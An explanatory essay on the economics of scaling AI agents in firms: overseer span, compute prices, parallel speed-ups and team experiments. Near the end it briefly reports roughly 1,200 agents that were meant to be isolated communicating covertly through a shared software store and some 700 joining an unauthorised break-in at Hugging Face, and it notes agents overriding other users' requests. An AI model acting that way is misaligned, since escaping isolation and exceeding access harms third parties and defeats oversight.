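# Human overseers or more AI copies: how firms will scale AI labour

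## The ways a firm can add AI labour

Companies have begun to give artificial intelligence (AI) whole tasks, where a few years ago they asked it single questions. A programmer can ask an AI system to fix a software bug, leave it for some hours to read the code, edit files and run tests, and come back to a finished fix. A firm that wants more of this work can run many copies of the system at once. It can also hire more people to direct the systems and check their output, or give the directing and checking to other AI systems. How firms combine these options affects how many people they employ, what those people do and what they earn.

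### Agents, copies and overseers

An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a file editor, with limited human input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar definition, but with "little to no human oversight". "Limited" is the better word for business use because firms choose how much oversight to pay for.

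Every AI agent runs on a trained model, which is a very large file of numbers. Any computer with the right chips can load the file, and each running instance is called a *copy*. A new accountant takes weeks to find and months to train, but every new copy of a model starts with everything the first one had. The economist Ben Shiller, interviewed in *‘The ideal number of human employees inside of any company is zero’* (Lichtenberg, 2026), points out that a firm can add such workers almost instantly, at any hour.

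That holds only while there are chips to run them on. *Compute* here means the chips, and the time on them, used to run a model. Many writers also count the hardware and data centres used to build a model, but a firm that rents a finished model pays by use. An *agent-hour* is one copy working for one hour, and compute has a price per agent-hour much as labour has an hourly wage.

*Overseer* here always means a person, never an AI system. Overseers do three separable things: they set goals, which includes answering questions that come up during a task; they check the output; and they answer for it, so that a customer, a manager or a court can hold somebody to account. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) divides the work similarly, with people who "direct the work, make the calls, and own the outcomes" as agents take over execution. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026)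 stress accountability in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, arguing that whoever delegates assigns authority and responsibility as well as dividing up the task.

These are separate tasks, though one person often does all three. A manager who signs a report that has already passed automatic tests is only answering for it, and a junior employee who reads an agent's code line by line may have had no say in what the code was for. Checking also has two parts, because a program can pass every test and still solve a problem the customer never had. *Verification cost* is the cost of establishing both that a piece of work is right and that it is what was wanted.

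The last term is *span*, written *s*, which is the number of agents one overseer handles at a time. It comes from the study of organisations, where "span of control" is an old term for the number of workers a manager can manage effectively. Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea to AI, asking how many agents one expert can watch before tiredness sets in and too many mistakes get through. Microsoft's *Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2025) calls the same quantity the "human-agent ratio" and recommends that firms track it. The report warns that capacity lies idle if there are too few agents per person, and that the person can no longer exercise judgment if there are too many.

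The number of agents one person can oversee depends heavily on how close the oversight is. With a "human in the loop", a person reviews and approves each action before the system takes it, and nobody can do that for many agents at once. Someone who looks only at finished work, or who steps in when an alarm goes off, can oversee more.

### What an overseen hour costs

Suppose a firm runs *N* copies at a time and each overseer handles *s* of them. The number of overseers it needs is

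H = N / s

With 100 copies and a span of 5, a firm needs 20 overseers. The same formula also limits how many copies a firm can use in the short run. A firm that has 20 people able to do this work and cannot hire more this month can use at most 100 copies under this arrangement. It could rent another in seconds, but nobody would be free to direct it.

Now the cost. Let *c* be the price of compute for one agent-hour and *w* the overseer's hourly wage. In one hour the firm pays *Nc* for compute and *Hw*, which is *Nw/s*, for people. Divide by *N*, and one overseen agent-hour costs

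c + w/s

In an invented example, compute costs $5 per agent-hour, an overseer costs $100 an hour, and each overseer supervises five agents (a span of 5). Each agent-hour then costs $25, made up of $5 for compute and $20 for the overseer's time. The table shows what happens when the firm improves either compute or oversight.

| Case | Compute per agent-hour | Oversight per agent-hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
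| Starting point (c = $5, w = $100, s = 5) | $5.00 | $20.00 | $25.00 |
| Compute price halved | $2.50 | $20.00 | $22.50 |
| Span doubled to 10 | $5.00 | $10.00 | $15.00 |
| Span raised to 20 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $10.00 |
| Span raised to 40 | $5.00 | $2.50 | $7.50 |

Halving the price of compute saves $2.50, while doubling the span saves $10, because people initially make up four-fifths of the bill. Each further doubling of the span saves half as much as the one before. Once the span reaches *w/c*, which is 20 here, people and compute cost the same, and halving the price of compute saves as much as doubling the span. Beyond that point, compute is the larger expense. A firm should therefore focus mostly on oversight if its experts are expensive and its spans are small, and mostly on the price of compute if its agents need almost no oversight.

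A larger span, though, leaves less human attention for each agent. At a span of 5, each agent gets twelve minutes an hour, and at 20 it gets three. The larger span is a real saving only if three minutes are enough, because the agents have become more reliable, automatic tests have taken over some of the checking, or the work matters less. Tomašev and colleagues make the general point that the best span depends on how the firm weighs cost against performance and reliability.

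The formula c + w/s also counts every hour of agent activity, whether or not it produces useful work. If overseers throw away a tenth of what the agents produce, the $25 agent-hour works out to about $27.80 per useful hour. Doubling the span would still lower that cost unless the usable share of the work fell by 40 percent or more. This adjustment covers only the waste that somebody notices, and leaves out faults that a hurried overseer misses and that reach a customer. The formula omits *coordination* too, meaning how well workers, human or AI, divide a task and combine their results as their number grows. A thousand copies may do much less than ten times the work of a hundred.

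### Rivals and complements

Copies and people sometimes compete for the same budget. If the firm with 100 copies raises its span from 5 copies per overseer to 20 and changes nothing else, it needs 5 overseers instead of 20, and 15 people lose their jobs.

But the cost of an agent-hour has also fallen from $25 to $10, so the firm may well want more agent-hours. If it expands tenfold, to 1,000 copies, it needs 1,000/20 = 50 overseers. That is two and a half times as many as it began with, even though each one now handles four times as many agents. The hourly wage bill for oversight rises from $2,000 to $5,000.

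Economists call two inputs *substitutes* when more of one lets a firm use less of the other, and *complements* when more of one makes the other more valuable. Serôdio (2026) argues in *Even superhuman AI may not replace jobs* that human labour adds nothing, even in combination with AI, where AI is a perfect substitute for people and cheap enough to run, but that where the two are complements, human labour is the scarce input and wages keep pace with output. AI copies and their overseers are strict complements, like lorries and drivers, when the span (the number of copies each overseer can supervise) is fixed. If the span increases, copies become substitutes for overseers for a given amount of work, though growth in the amount of work can offset this.

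The firm needs more overseers only if the number of copies grows faster than span does. In the example, the break-even is 400 copies. If a 60 percent price cut leads the firm to use fewer than four times as many agent-hours, it employs fewer overseers than before. Whether use grows by more than that depends on how much more of that kind of work people want done.

### Two expectations, and AI that supervises AI

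Patel (2025), in *What fully automated firms will look like*, imagines a company whose workers and managers are all AI copies, so that filling a role costs only the compute it uses. Patel has only 25 percent confidence in this picture. In the terms above, w/s falls to zero, leaving only *c*.

Others expect people to mostly supervise AI. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, predict that a growing share of human jobs will consist of controlling AI and specifying what it should do. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, compares the future knowledge worker to a crane operator, who controls the machine that does the lifting. On this view, *N* keeps growing faster than *s*, so people stay busy.

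Both approaches can coexist in an economy. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) predicts that some institutions will become hybrids of people and AI, and that others will become agent-only where agents are faster or cheaper.

A firm can reduce human supervision without eliminating it by having AI systems supervise other AI systems and keeping a few people above them. Suppose one supervising copy oversees ten working copies, costs the same to run as each of them, and passes on so few questions that one person can oversee a hundred working copies. Each working agent-hour then costs $6.50: $5 for its own compute, $0.50 for its share of the supervising copy and $1 for its share of the human overseer. A thousand working copies need 10 human overseers, compared with 200 if each person oversaw five copies directly.

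Anthropic has run something close to this. In September 2026 it published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check line by line. (The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2.) One researcher and dozens of agents wrote the proof in 11 days. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) reports that a team of agents later did the same without a researcher directing them. One lead agent split up the problem and assigned the parts to 999 helpers, and an automatic grader checked each submission. The team finished in 28.7 hours, which amounts to 28,700 agent-hours. If each person could supervise five agents, human supervision would have required 200 people working for the full 28.7 hours.

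People still chose the theorem, wrote the 60 statements that the agents had to prove, supplied 47 smaller results from the September proof and built the enclosed environment in which the agents worked. They set the goals and kept responsibility, while machines took over management and checking.

The task was also especially well suited to this arrangement, because a computer can check whether a proof in Lean, the programming language the agents used, is valid. Tomašev and colleagues class mathematical proofs as tasks that can be checked automatically, whereas open-ended research requires either workers one already trusts or expensive, labour-intensive oversight. Most of what firms do cannot be checked automatically. An AI supervisor judging a marketing plan may share the blind spots of the agents that wrote it, most obviously when all of them are copies of one model.

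### When the worker knows more than the overseer

Human overseers have so far been able to tell good work from bad, given enough time, and with present AI systems this is still partly true. *Superintelligence* means AI that outperforms the best humans at practically every cognitive task, including management. The value of having a human check such an AI's work is doubtful.

Suppose an agent gets 990 pieces of work in 1,000 right, and a human reviewer judges any piece correctly nine times in ten. The reviewer catches 9 of the 10 bad pieces but also rejects 99 of the good ones. Even before counting the reviewer's pay, acting on those rejections makes sense only if letting a bad piece through does more than 11 times the harm of throwing a good one away. That may be true of a bridge design. If the agent improves to 999 in 1,000, the figure rises to 111. If the work also becomes so hard to follow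 that the reviewer's verdicts are no better than chance, a rejection carries no information, whatever the stakes. This has already happened in chess, where Narayanan and Kapoor observe that a person teamed with a chess program can hardly do better than defer to it. They doubt that many real-world tasks will follow, and they reject "superintelligence" as a useful concept because people can use AI to extend their own abilities.

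Suppose they are wrong about that. The calculation still covers only whether the work is right, and an owner also wants to know whether it is what they wanted. Humans start with an advantage in judging this, because even a system that plans better than any manager has to get its goals from somewhere, and people's wishes are partly private and partly unformed until they face a choice. People could therefore go on setting goals after they stop checking the work, although this might occupy very few of them. Setting goals would also give an owner less control than it seems to, because an owner who cannot follow the work may be unable to tell whether the system has kept to the goal.

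Scarce compute is another reason for firms to keep human workers. Serôdio argues that even where AI can do every task more cheaply than humans, a firm with limited chips may do best to use them on the tasks where AI's advantage is greatest and leave the rest to humans. This is the principle of comparative advantage, and it could preserve a good deal of human work. It gives less support for keeping humans to check AI work, because a checker's low price only matters if their verdicts are useful.

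A person can be responsible for work without knowing more than the worker, as company directors already are for engineering they could not do themselves. The economist Daniel Susskind, whom Microsoft cites, lists moral judgment among the reasons human work may persist as AI grows more capable. Microsoft's example is a lawyer in a high-stakes negotiation, where society expects a person to be responsible for the consequences. A firm might keep paying overseers solely to take that responsibility. The amount of AI labour each one oversees would then depend on how much liability one person can credibly carry, and hardly at all on how much work a person can read in an hour.

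## What another copy costs and how much work it adds

A firm has to decide how many copies to run, however it divides goal-setting, checking and responsibility between people and machines. The answer depends partly on *c*, the price of compute for one agent-hour (an invented $5 in the earlier examples), but more on how much useful work the next copy adds. Ten copies sometimes do ten times as much work as one, but they can also do less than one would alone.

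### Copying and running

Training a leading model takes months on a large stock of chips, but copying the finished file costs almost nothing. Often a supplier doesn't even need to copy it, because it can load the model onto a group of chips once and serve many customers at the same time. An extra "copy" is then one more stream of work run through the model already loaded.

Each stream uses chip time. A language model produces its output one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for every token the chips calculate with billions of the model's numbers. The chips also have to store a record of what the agent has read and written so far, called the KV cache. This record grows as the task goes on, and chip memory is limited, so the chips can serve fewer streams at once when tasks are long.

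*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) argues that a person with a rare skill earns a premium because nobody can produce more people like them at short notice, while a copy's skill earns no such premium because anyone can have another copy for the price of the compute. This somewhat oversimplifies the case of a closed model, since a developer without close rivals can charge more than its chips cost, and list prices include whatever margin it takes.

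### The price of an agent-hour

Suppliers of closed models usually charge by the token, and they charge more for *output*, the text a model writes, than for *input*, the text it reads. The technology site Noqta lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model meant for long tasks, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Claude Sonnet 5, meant for quick exchanges, costs $3 and $15.

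Turning this into an hourly price requires the number of tokens an agent uses in an hour, which can be estimated from one very large run. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), an interview with the OpenAI researcher, reports that the run used 10,000 agents and 130 billion tokens over 88 hours. If all the agents worked throughout, that makes 880,000 agent-hours and about 148,000 tokens per agent-hour, or 41 a second.

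The table counts those 148,000 tokens as output and adds different assumed amounts of input. An agent that mostly thinks reads little, while one that works through a large codebase may read millions of tokens an hour.

| Input tokens per agent-hour | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $7.40 | $2.22 |
| 1 million | $17.40 | $5.22 |
| 5 million | $57.40 | $17.22 |

Suppliers commonly give a large discount on text the model has just processed, so an agent that rereads the same files can cost less than the figure in the bottom row. A fair working range for these two models is $2 to $20 an hour, which includes the invented $5.

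The choice of model also changes how much the span matters. With an overseer at $100 an hour and one million input tokens, compute becomes the larger part of the bill once a person handles more than about 6 agents running Fable 5, or about 19 running Sonnet 5.

A firm can pay less with an *open-weight* model, one whose trained weights anyone can download, because it can rent chips directly or choose among competing hosts. If such a model cost a tenth of Fable 5's rates, the hourly cost in the middle row would fall from $17.40 to $1.74. But at a span of 5, each agent-hour also requires $20 of an overseer's time, so the full cost would fall only from $37.40 to $21.74. The cheaper model would then be the better buy unless the usable share of its work was more than 42 percent lower than Fable 5's.

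Some weaker models cost more per attempt than stronger ones. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, reports results from SciUniverse, a set of 92 tasks in a partly automated scientific laboratory. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 45.3 percent of the tasks at $40.61 per task, and Claude Opus 5 passed 30.5 percent at $46.31. Dividing cost by pass rate gives about $90 per completed task for Fable and about $152 for Opus. These figures assume that checking whether an attempt passed costs the firm nothing.

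### When every firm wants more copies

Imas and colleagues assume in their model that firms can rent machines at a fixed price and copy them without limit. This is usually close to true for a single firm, but it holds for all firms together only if suppliers can add chips as fast as demand grows, and a data centre takes much longer to build than an agent takes to start.

If a supplier's chips can produce a million tokens a second from a given model, they can run at most about 24,000 agents at 41 tokens a second each. If customers want 50,000 agents, the supplier has to raise its price, make customers wait, slow every agent down or offer a smaller model. The Navier–Stokes run alone would have used about two-fifths of this hypothetical capacity for most of four days.

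Better models may make the shortage worse. Clark notes in another issue of the newsletter that Patel expects compute to become more expensive as models get smarter. This could happen because an hour of chip time is worth more to a buyer when it can replace an hour of an engineer's work than when it can only answer questions. Better engineering eases the shortage by getting more tokens out of each chip, and it is hard to say which effect will be larger in a given year.

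The number of tokens per job is also changing. In an essay introduced by *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that agents can do increasingly long tasks, but that the dollar cost of those tasks may be growing even faster. A firm that uses this year's cost per job to budget for next year's agents could therefore badly misjudge its spending, even if the price of a token falls.

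### The part of a job that must run in one piece

Suppose a firm can afford as many copies as it likes. How much faster will they finish a job? The computer designer Gene Amdahl gave the standard answer in 1967, for machines with many processors. Let *p* be the share of the job that several copies can work on at once, and *n* the number of copies. If one copy needs one unit of time for the whole job, the indivisible part still takes 1 − p, and the copies together get through the rest in p/n. The speed-up is therefore

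1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

If a tenth of the job can't be divided among copies, the divisible share, *p*, is 0.9. Ten copies then finish the job 5.3 times as fast as one, a hundred finish it 9.2 times as fast, and a thousand 9.9 times. No number of copies can make the job more than ten times as fast, because the indivisible tenth always takes the same time. For a thousand copies to work five hundred times as fast as one, 99.9 percent of the job must be divisible.

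Copies that are waiting cost little if the firm pays by the token, but a lot if it rents chips by the hour. In the example, a firm that reserves chips for a hundred copies until the job is done pays for 10.9 times as many chip-hours as a firm that uses one copy.

In a business, the part of the work that can't be divided is often a wait for something outside the computer, such as a delivery, a laboratory result or an overseer's decision. AI research has the same problem. *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！*, 许's account of the Brown interview for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports Brown's view that mathematics depends almost entirely on thinking, while machine-learning researchers must train models and wait for results, often one experiment after another. A thousand extra agents can plan the next experiment sooner without making the current one finish any faster.

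Amdahl's law treats work as either divisible or indivisible, but real projects have more structure than that. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates tasks as networks of steps in which each step can start only when the steps it builds on are finished. In the simplest of its simulated teams, a coordinator starts a new agent on a ready step whenever an existing agent has run out of ready steps. As an invented example, a project might have twelve one-hour steps, with a longest chain of four dependent steps. One agent would need twelve hours. Three agents might finish in four hours if the steps fit together well, in which case a fourth agent would add nothing. In general, *n* agents can't finish in less time than the total work divided by *n*, or the length of the longest chain, whichever is greater.

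These are upper limits because they assume that dividing the job takes no effort, that every copy has the information it needs and that the finished pieces fit together.

### Early experiments with teams

Imas and colleagues give reasons why copies might meet those assumptions better than people do. Copies of one model have identical weights. They can hand over an entire codebase or a full record of their work, where a person would hand over a summary, and they have no careers to protect. In practice, teams of agents have been much worse at working together than these reasons suggest.

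In *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) draw on the study of firms to point out that lines of communication multiply as an organisation grows. Ten agents form 45 possible pairs, and 100 agents form 4,950. If every agent reads what every other agent writes, the total reading grows roughly with the square of the number of agents.

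*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found this pattern in the number of tokens its teams used. In teams that worked at all, performance rose, peaked and then fell as repeated information and conflicting arguments accumulated. The decline was steep on abstract algebra and formal logic. With Llama-3.1-70B, a small and old model by late-2026 standards, accuracy dropped by 27.45 percent between one agent and eight. Extra agents did less harm on questions of fact, where one of them might know the answer.

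Many teams also fail outright. In *Why do multi-agent LLM systems fail?* (2025), Cemri and colleagues studied teams built on large language models (LLMs), and Imas and colleagues cite failure rates of 41 to 87 percent from that work. They attribute the failures to agents working at cross purposes, context lost in handovers between agents, and ineffective checks. For instance, one agent might rename a database field while another keeps writing code for the old name. The causes are more informative than the failure rates, which don't show how a single agent would have done on the same tasks.

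Kim, Gu, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made that comparison. They ran a single agent and several kinds of team on six benchmarks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In an *independent* team the agents work without talking to each other, while in the others they communicate or report to a coordinator. The results depended heavily on the task:

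| Task | Result compared with a single agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 57 to 80.8 percent better, for every kind of team |
| Difficult web searches | 35 percent worse for independent teams, modestly better for more structured ones |
| Planning in which each step depends on the last | 39 to 70 percent worse |

These are relative changes, so if a single agent got 30 percent of the financial tasks right, an 80.8 percent improvement would take a team to about 54 percent. Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* explains the split by whether the work can run in parallel. A financial question may need revenue figures, costs and market data that different agents can look up separately. In a plan, each step depends on the exact outcome of the one before, so an agent that has seen only part of the history is at a disadvantage.

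Imas and colleagues also report from the same experiments that uncoordinated teams amplified earlier errors by up to 17.2 times. Even rare losses of information add up over a chain of agents. If each handover preserves everything the next agent needs 98 percent of the time, ten handovers in a row will all do so 82 percent of the time.

Kim and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, as did Cemri and colleagues, and models have improved a great deal since. The differences between tasks may hold for longer than the exact numbers. Kim and colleagues found that the effect of each way of organising a team changed with model ability at almost the same rate in all three companies' models, which suggests that the pattern isn't specific to one model.

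### Copies that make the same mistakes

Firms can avoid most of these problems by giving the same question to many copies that don't communicate with each other, then taking a vote. But copies of one model tend to be wrong about the same things.

Yang, Qu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, measured accuracy when agents with the same model, instructions and settings vote on an answer. Accuracy improved over the first few agents, and then the gain from each new one quickly fell towards zero. Yang and colleagues explain this by counting the sources of information that don't repeat each other, because a team of fifty agents may contain only a handful of them.

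A standard formula from statistics shows why a ceiling appears. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ (zero for unrelated errors, one for identical errors), then *n* agents carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.2, ten agents are worth 3.6 independent agents and a hundred are worth 4.8. The total can never pass 5.

Bertalanič and Fortuna's *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a way to measure this in real teams. The title refers to the engineer Max Ringelmann, who found that people pulling a rope together each pull less hard than they do alone. Bertalanič and Fortuna fit a two-parameter curve to a small pilot and use it to estimate how many agents in a larger team would add independent evidence. If the parameter β is close to zero, the team has hit a hard ceiling, but if it is clearly positive,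 more agents still help. The method applies separately to how varied the answers are and to how often agents are right or wrong together, which is useful because fifty differently worded answers may all contain the same error.

A firm can use β to decide what to buy. If β is near zero in a pilot, the firm has reason to try a different model, different instructions or access to different data, any of which may add more than another ninety identical copies.

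### What newer models do in teams

By autumn 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic sold agents that could start helper agents, give each one part of a task and combine the results. Ord's essay *Swarm Scaling* (2026) compares such teams with a single agent that works for longer. A team of four needed about twice as many tokens in total to reach the same performance. Each member therefore used about half as many tokens as the single agent, and since the four worked in parallel, they could in theory finish in half the time.

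Ord describes the pattern with an exponent, λ. Multiplying the number of agents by *k* helps as much as giving one agent k^λ times as many tokens. With perfect teamwork, λ would be 1. Imas and colleagues give Ord's range as 0.48 to 0.68, so having ten times as many agents helps as much as giving one agent 3 to 5 times as many tokens. The next table shows what these exponents would imply for larger teams.

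| Agents | Speed-up over one agent | Total tokens, as a multiple of one agent's |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.9 to 2.6 | 1.6 to 2.1 |
| 10 | 3.0 to 4.8 | 2.1 to 3.3 |
| 100 | 9 to 23 | 4 to 11 |
| 1,000 | 28 to 110 | 9 to 36 |

The lower rows are guesswork. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) fits similar curves to tests of one, four and sixteen agents on web searches and on exploiting known software flaws, but warns against extending the curves to larger populations. Many different curves would fit data from just three team sizes.

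On this evidence, a firm that adds agents to a job finishes sooner but pays more. A job that would take one agent 100 hours at $17.40 an hour would cost $1,740. Ten agents would finish it in 21 to 33 hours and cost $3,600 to $5,800, so each hour saved costs an extra $24 to $60. That is worth paying if a factory is idle until the software works, but not if nobody will look at the result for days. Imas and colleagues argue that the exponent probably understates what teams are worth because it leaves out the value of finishing sooner.

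A lone agent may also do worse on very long jobs than Ord's comparison implies, because a model can keep only so much text in view, about a million tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Beyond that, software has to compress the earlier part of the record, which loses detail. Ord accepts that this would flatten the single agent's curve and could favour teams at large scales. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* adds that teams can save memory. An agent that does five unrelated subtasks in a row keeps the record of the first four in memory while it works on the fifth, whereas five agents each keep only their own. Epoch AI still counts the total cost of running a team as a reason against using one.

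In software tests, the gains from using a team of agents vary widely. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) tested GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding benchmark. Each model ran as a single agent and as a team, at medium and maximum effort, a setting for how long the model reasons. Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents, and the difference in score was statistically significant only for Sol at medium effort. Vals AI suggests that firms compare a team with the simpler option of letting one agent reason for longer.

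*Agensh* (2026) tested much larger teams. It gave agents running GPT-5.6 Sol six hours to reproduce existing software, and scored them by the share of tests their version passed. Across five programs, one agent passed 19.3 percent of tests, 8 agents passed 20.7 percent, 32 passed 26.5 percent and 128 passed 28.8 percent. The experiment continued to 1,024 agents on one of the programs, the document converter pandoc, where one agent passed 33.9 percent, 128 passed 50.9 percent and 1,024 passed 55.1 percent.

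If every agent worked on pandoc for the full six hours at $5 per agent-hour, going from 1 agent to 128 would cost about $3,800 and add 17 percentage points, or roughly $220 a point. Going from 128 to 1,024 would cost about $26,900 more and add another 4 points, or about $6,500 a point. The second step might still make sense for software that a great many people use.

*Agensh* held the time fixed and let compute grow with the team, so it doesn't show whether one agent with 128 times as long would have done as well. Researchers at Stanford University compared single agents and teams with equal compute. The Decoder's *Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* reports that the apparent advantage of teams came largely from using more compute, with some important exceptions. This agrees with Ord's finding and with most of Vals AI's measurements. A firm that can wait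 should usually try a better model or a longer run before a team.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes run seems to be the best example of what large teams can do. In less than four days, it solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. It used 130 billion tokens, which Patel compares to one person thinking full-time for 4,000 years.

According to 許, Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, credits the success mainly to a very strong general model and says that using many agents contributed at most 10 percent. Imas and colleagues report the estimate as covering recent breakthroughs in general. The figure is one researcher's judgement and isn't based on an experiment, but it comes from someone with good reason to think well of agent teams.

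In the Patel interview, Brown explains why 10,000 agents matter so little. He says models do better the longer they think, but nobody wants to wait three years for an answer. Running agents side by side shortens the wait, but it is less efficient because no single agent has all the context. The number of agents mostly affects how soon an answer arrives, while the model's ability determines whether it can find one.

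Ord's exponents come from small teams, but if they hold for 10,000 agents, they give a rough estimate of the time saved. The run would have done 83 to 525 times the work of a single agent over the same 88 hours. One agent would have needed between ten months and a little over five years to do the same work. At Fable 5's output price, used here only for scale, the run's 130 billion tokens would cost $6.5 million, and the single agent's tokens would cost roughly $54,000 to $340,000. But no single agent could keep billions of tokens in view, so the slower, cheaper option may not have existed.

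Anthropic's two proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem allow a similar comparison. The later team of 1,000 agents took about a ninth as long as the first, much smaller team, and it had a head start from the earlier proof. Speed therefore rose much less than in proportion to the number of agents, though the two runs differ in too many ways to estimate an exponent from them.

Getting that many agents to divide work sensibly is still hard. According to Imas and colleagues, OpenAI's researchers found that agents trained to work as a team easily slip into working separately. Agents can also coordinate when they are not supposed to. During tests of hacking ability in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated found a shared store of software, turned it into a message board and exchanged 70,000 messages, many of them based on false beliefs about how the agents would be graded. About 700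 of the agents then took part in an unauthorised break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A firm that runs a large team therefore has to pay to isolate and monitor its agents, as well as for tokens.

People who follow the field disagree about how much teamwork among AI agents will improve. Mollick (2026), in *The Dot and the Swarm*, had expected that managers would need to design teams of agents carefully, much as they would build a company, but now thinks AI can learn to organise work too. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that running large numbers of agents in parallel will bring dramatic gains in ability. Both could be right, because a team that organises itself saves a manager's time even if it can't solve anything that one agent couldn't solve given enough time. How well agents coordinate matters greatly in the model of Imas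 and colleagues, where coordination determines how large a firm can profitably grow.

### Work that gains from more copies

The clearest gains come from independent jobs. A firm with 10,000 insurance claims to assess can give each claim to a separate copy. The copies exchange nothing, so λ is effectively 1 and the cost per claim stays the same whether the firm runs ten copies or a thousand. Most of the experiments above put a team on a single task, so they provide little evidence about this kind of work, which is common in large firms. The supply of compute and the time people need to check the results limit how far firms can scale it.

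Extra copies also suit searching for one good answer among many attempts. Chai's simulations score such work by the best result found, and routine work by the share of steps finished. If the quality of independent attempts follows a bell curve, the best of 10 will on average be 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical attempt, the best of 100 will be 2.5 better and the best of 1,000 will be 3.2 better. Each tenfold increase in cost therefore brings a smaller improvement than the last. The extra attempts help only if the firm can recognise the best one, which is why large teams have worked well in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof.

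A single large project benefits from more copies if somebody can divide it into parts with clear boundaries. Anthropic observes that agents work together efficiently when each can treat another as a tool that takes a well-defined request and returns a well-defined result, but struggle when they have to work as long-term colleagues without a clear hierarchy. Agents can work in the first way when looking up figures for a financial report, or when writing separate modules of a program once the connections between them are fixed. Planning a product launch is better left to one agent that can see the whole history, because each decision changes the next.

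Adding copies can do harm when they serve different people and share a resource. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) tested recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four simulated settings where several users relied on agents to share things such as a compute budget, a codebase or the money for a group meal. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. Some teams stalled as they grew, and some agents overrode other users' requests. A designated leader and clearly stated priorities helped agents that shared a budget. For the group meals, preventing agents from ordering until they had read their messages fixed more failed orders than rerunning the task did. A company that gives every department its own agents should expect the same conflicts over shared budgets and code, and may do better with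 fewer agents and one of them in charge.

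## How many AI agents one person can oversee

In the cost example at the start, raising the span from 5 agents per overseer to 10 cut the price of an overseen agent-hour from $25 to $15. A firm can't raise the span at will, because each agent takes up some of an overseer's time. How much depends on the work, how long the agent can be left alone, and how carefully the overseer checks the results.

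### Where an overseer's time goes

A programmer who directs several coding agents first has to tell each one what to do, which may take a minute for a small bug and an afternoon for a new feature. Agents then come back with questions, and usually do nothing until they get an answer. The programmer also has to review finished work. Each time the programmer switches to another agent, they have to remember what its task was, what it has tried and what is still undecided.

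Agents take less time to oversee when their tasks are similar. Ten agents assessing the same kind of insurance claim can share one set of instructions, and the overseer can move easily from one to the next. If the ten agents are working on different projects, each needs its own instructions, and the overseer has to recall the background at every switch. An overseer who saves five minutes by hurrying the instructions may lose that time later, because the agent may ask more questions or hand in work that takes longer to review.

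### The fan-out formula

Robotics researchers met this problem more than twenty years ago, when they wanted one operator to control several robots. They used the term *fan-out* for the number of robots one person can operate, which is the same as the span. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich measured a robot's autonomy by its *neglect time*, which is how long it can keep working while the operator ignores it.

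Let *T* be the time an agent runs unattended and *a* the attention it needs before it can run again. The span is then

s = T/a + 1

Suppose each agent runs for 30 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention. After starting the first agent, the overseer has time to attend to six others before the first is ready again, so one person can oversee seven agents.

The same result follows from the share of the overseer's time that one agent uses, which Olsen and Goodrich call "robot attention demand". Here each agent needs 5 minutes in every 35, or a seventh of the overseer's time, so one person can oversee seven agents.

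A firm partly chooses how long its agents can go unattended. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, used "neglect tolerance" to work out how many robots an operator's free time could support. A robot's performance typically gets worse the longer nobody attends to it, so *T* is the time until the work falls below an acceptable standard. A firm that accepts rougher work can leave the same agents alone for longer, so each person can oversee more of them.

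The time a person spends attending to an agent is harder to measure than the time the agent spends running, because some of that attention is thinking that leaves no trace in a log. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood measured fan-out and the robots' activity first, then used the equation to calculate the effort per robot. A firm could do the same. If a person can keep four agents busy and each completes a full round in an hour, then a round takes about 15 minutes of the person's attention, even if the person's own estimate differs.

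A span of seven is still the most that the example allows, and real overseers will manage fewer. If the overseer needs 3 minutes each time to recall what an agent was doing, the attention per round rises from 5 minutes to 8 and the span falls to 4.75. The formula also assumes that agents finish one at a time, at even intervals. In practice, three may finish together and then none for twenty minutes. The standard queueing model for one person looking after several machines gives a rough estimate of the loss. If the run and attention times vary randomly around averages of 30 and 5 minutes, each of the seven agents waits about 8 minutes per round for the overseer. The overseer gets through just under 10 rounds an hour instead of 12, and is idle for almost a fifth of the time. With five agents, the wait falls to about 4 minutes.

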